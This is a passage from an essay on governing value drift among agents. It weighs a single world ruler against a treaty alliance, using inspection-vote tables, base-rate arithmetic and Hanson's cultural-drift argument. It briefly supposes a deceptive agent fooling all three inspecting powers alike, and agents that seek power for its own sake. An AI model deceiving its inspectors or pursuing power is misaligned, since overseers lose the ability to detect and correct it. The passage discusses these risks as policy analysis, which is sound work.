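Treaty members could get part of this benefit from cryptographic methods that prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. But rivals would have to trust the software. Assadi cites a 2015 contest to write innocent-looking code with a hidden flaw. The code was supposed to compare measurements of a warhead with a trusted reference and report only whether they matched. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A government could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

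Finally, a ruler could act on suspicion without asking anyone's permission. It could shut down a suspect design within days, whereas the EU spent years trying to change Hungary's policies.

A ruler's speed is less useful when most suspicions are wrong. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It would probably find all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a threat. A ruler scanning for a new, harmful type of agent would have the same problem while the type was still rare. If the type grew to half the population, 99 per cent of flagged agents would be harmful, but the ruler would have to shut down half the world's agents.

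A treaty could allow fast action by letting a majority of its members decide. Suppose three powers inspect each agent separately, each judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table compares the three powers with a single ruler whose inspectors are equally accurate.

| Who can shut an agent down | Harmful agents shut down | Harmless agents shut down |
|---|---|---|
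| A single ruler | 90% | 10% |
| Any one of three powers | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three powers | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three powers together | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three powers to agree does better than a single ruler on both counts. The advantage disappears if a deceptive agent fools all three in the same way, or if the powers vote to protect their allies, as Hungary and Poland promised to do.

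A ruler could also set up three separate agencies, but their staff would all depend on the same superior. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials in a dictatorship may hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. The agencies might therefore make the same mistakes.

### What a ruler adds to the danger

The ruler's values could drift too. A human ruler's successors may hold different values, and an AI ruler may change as it learns. When Hungary's government moved away from the EU's values, other governments could object, take it to court and withhold money. Under a world government, there would be no other governments to do these things.

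The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, considers a global totalitarian state the worst case for human freedom. Its leaders would have no outside world in which to see that a better way of life was possible. The state could also stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might make it more stable.

Officials can also misuse powers that a government introduced for good reasons. During the pandemic, a colour-coded health app determined whether people in China could travel. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan tried to protest after a corruption scandal, and local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by turning their codes red, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. A ruler with the power to eliminate dangerous values could use that power against agents that merely criticised the ruler's policies.

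A ruler that did not set out to abuse its power might still do so because it could not tell who was loyal. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on their own supporters. Iran's new government executed or imprisoned thousands of people, including some who had risked their lives protesting against the Shah. Its leaders had seen the Shah's apparent support collapse, so they had reason to doubt the support they seemed to have. No amount of loyal behaviour could fully reassure them, because disloyal people would behave the same way.

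Relaxing control can be dangerous for the ruler as well. Kuran argues that easing repression helped set off both the French and Iranian revolutions by making it safer for people to reveal what they already thought. A ruler that had suppressed certain values for decades might therefore be afraid to stop, even if it came to regret the policy.

Joe Carlsmith takes these dangers seriously, although he thinks competition may need strict limits. These could include bans on creating agents that want power for its own sake, and restrictions on reproduction, technological progress and the settlement of space. He compares such limits to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He warns that people who favour central control tend to imagine their preferred version of it, when the real one might be totalitarian, incompetent or stagnant.

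Carlsmith also doubts that such control is possible. Selection happens at many levels, including inside the institutions that are supposed to prevent it, and a ruler would have to control it without ending all learning and growth. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from agents that want power for its own sake. This supports controlling selection, but not necessarily through a single ruler.

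### Could too little competition cause drift?

Robin Hanson's worry about human cultures suggests that suppressing selection could cause values to drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that will leave the road unless its steering is good enough for the speed and the bends. For cultures, the steering comes from variety and selection. Three centuries ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and when one adopted norms that weakened it, its neighbours soon replaced it. Now there is largely one global elite culture, and cultures hardly ever die. Hanson suspects that its norms have been drifting in harmful directions, most clearly towards having too few children. A ruler that suppressed selection everywhere would reduce the remaining selection pressure.

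A random walk shows why this matters. Suppose a norm moves a typical distance of 1 in a random direction each year. If nothing corrects it, its typical distance from where it began is √n after n years, which is 10 after a century and 20 after four. If selection removes a tenth of the accumulated change each year, the typical distance levels off at

1 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3

Ending selection would then stop values from moving steadily towards growth, but leave them free to wander.

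*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a podcaster who interviewed Hanson, questions his forecast that a shrinking population will nearly stop innovation. It quotes the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think that education and scientific institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. AI systems could also take over much of the work of innovation.

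A stronger reply is that selection corrects norms towards whatever helps a culture spread, which may not be good for the people in it. The peasant cultures Hanson describes stayed adapted partly through war, famine and disease, and he accepts that reviving these would do severe harm. He answers that a culture has to survive to achieve anything else. But a culture only has to grow as fast as its rivals if they can replace it. He expects small religious groups such as the Amish, who double about every 20 years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. Three centuries of such growth would multiply a group by 2^15, or about 33,000. If a ruler or treaty limited how far any group could expand, slower-growing cultures would only need to sustain themselves.

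People could also make the correction themselves instead of relying on selection. If they noticed unwanted changes in their norms and reversed a tenth of the accumulated change each year, the norms would stay just as close to a target they had chosen.

People would still have to notice the changes, which is easier when they can compare their society with others. Blocs with fixed shares of resources could try different norms and copy whatever worked, without any bloc being destroyed. A ruler could allow similar experiments, but it could also end them. Hanson would doubt that copying is enough, because people copy whoever has high status, and he thinks that what gives people status is drifting too.

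### When a treaty becomes a singleton

An alliance that permanently controlled selection everywhere would count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, even if it had ten equal members. Today's global institutions mostly have to rely on incentives such as market access or aid, but Assadi says they would have become a world government if they could directly enforce their decisions. A treaty strong enough to stop value drift might therefore count as a ruler by either standard.

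This makes it true almost by definition that only a singleton can control selection. But that does not mean one person, government or AI system should hold all the power. The alliance's members could keep their own armies and inspectors, require a two-thirds vote to shut down a type of agent, and prevent any single member from changing the rules.

Such an alliance would still have to restrict its members' freedom to leave. A member might want to leave because it believed the alliance's values had gone wrong, or because it wanted to release unrestrained agents. In the second case, it could eventually outgrow the rest, as the outsider did in an earlier example. The alliance could let members leave only if they remained bound by the limits on growth, and it would need enough power to enforce those limits on former members.

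The remaining choice is whether the members should keep enough independent power to resist the alliance. If they do, they can stop it from enforcing bad values, but they may also be able to break it up and restart the competition. If they give that power up, the alliance is more secure, but they have no way to correct it if its values drift.
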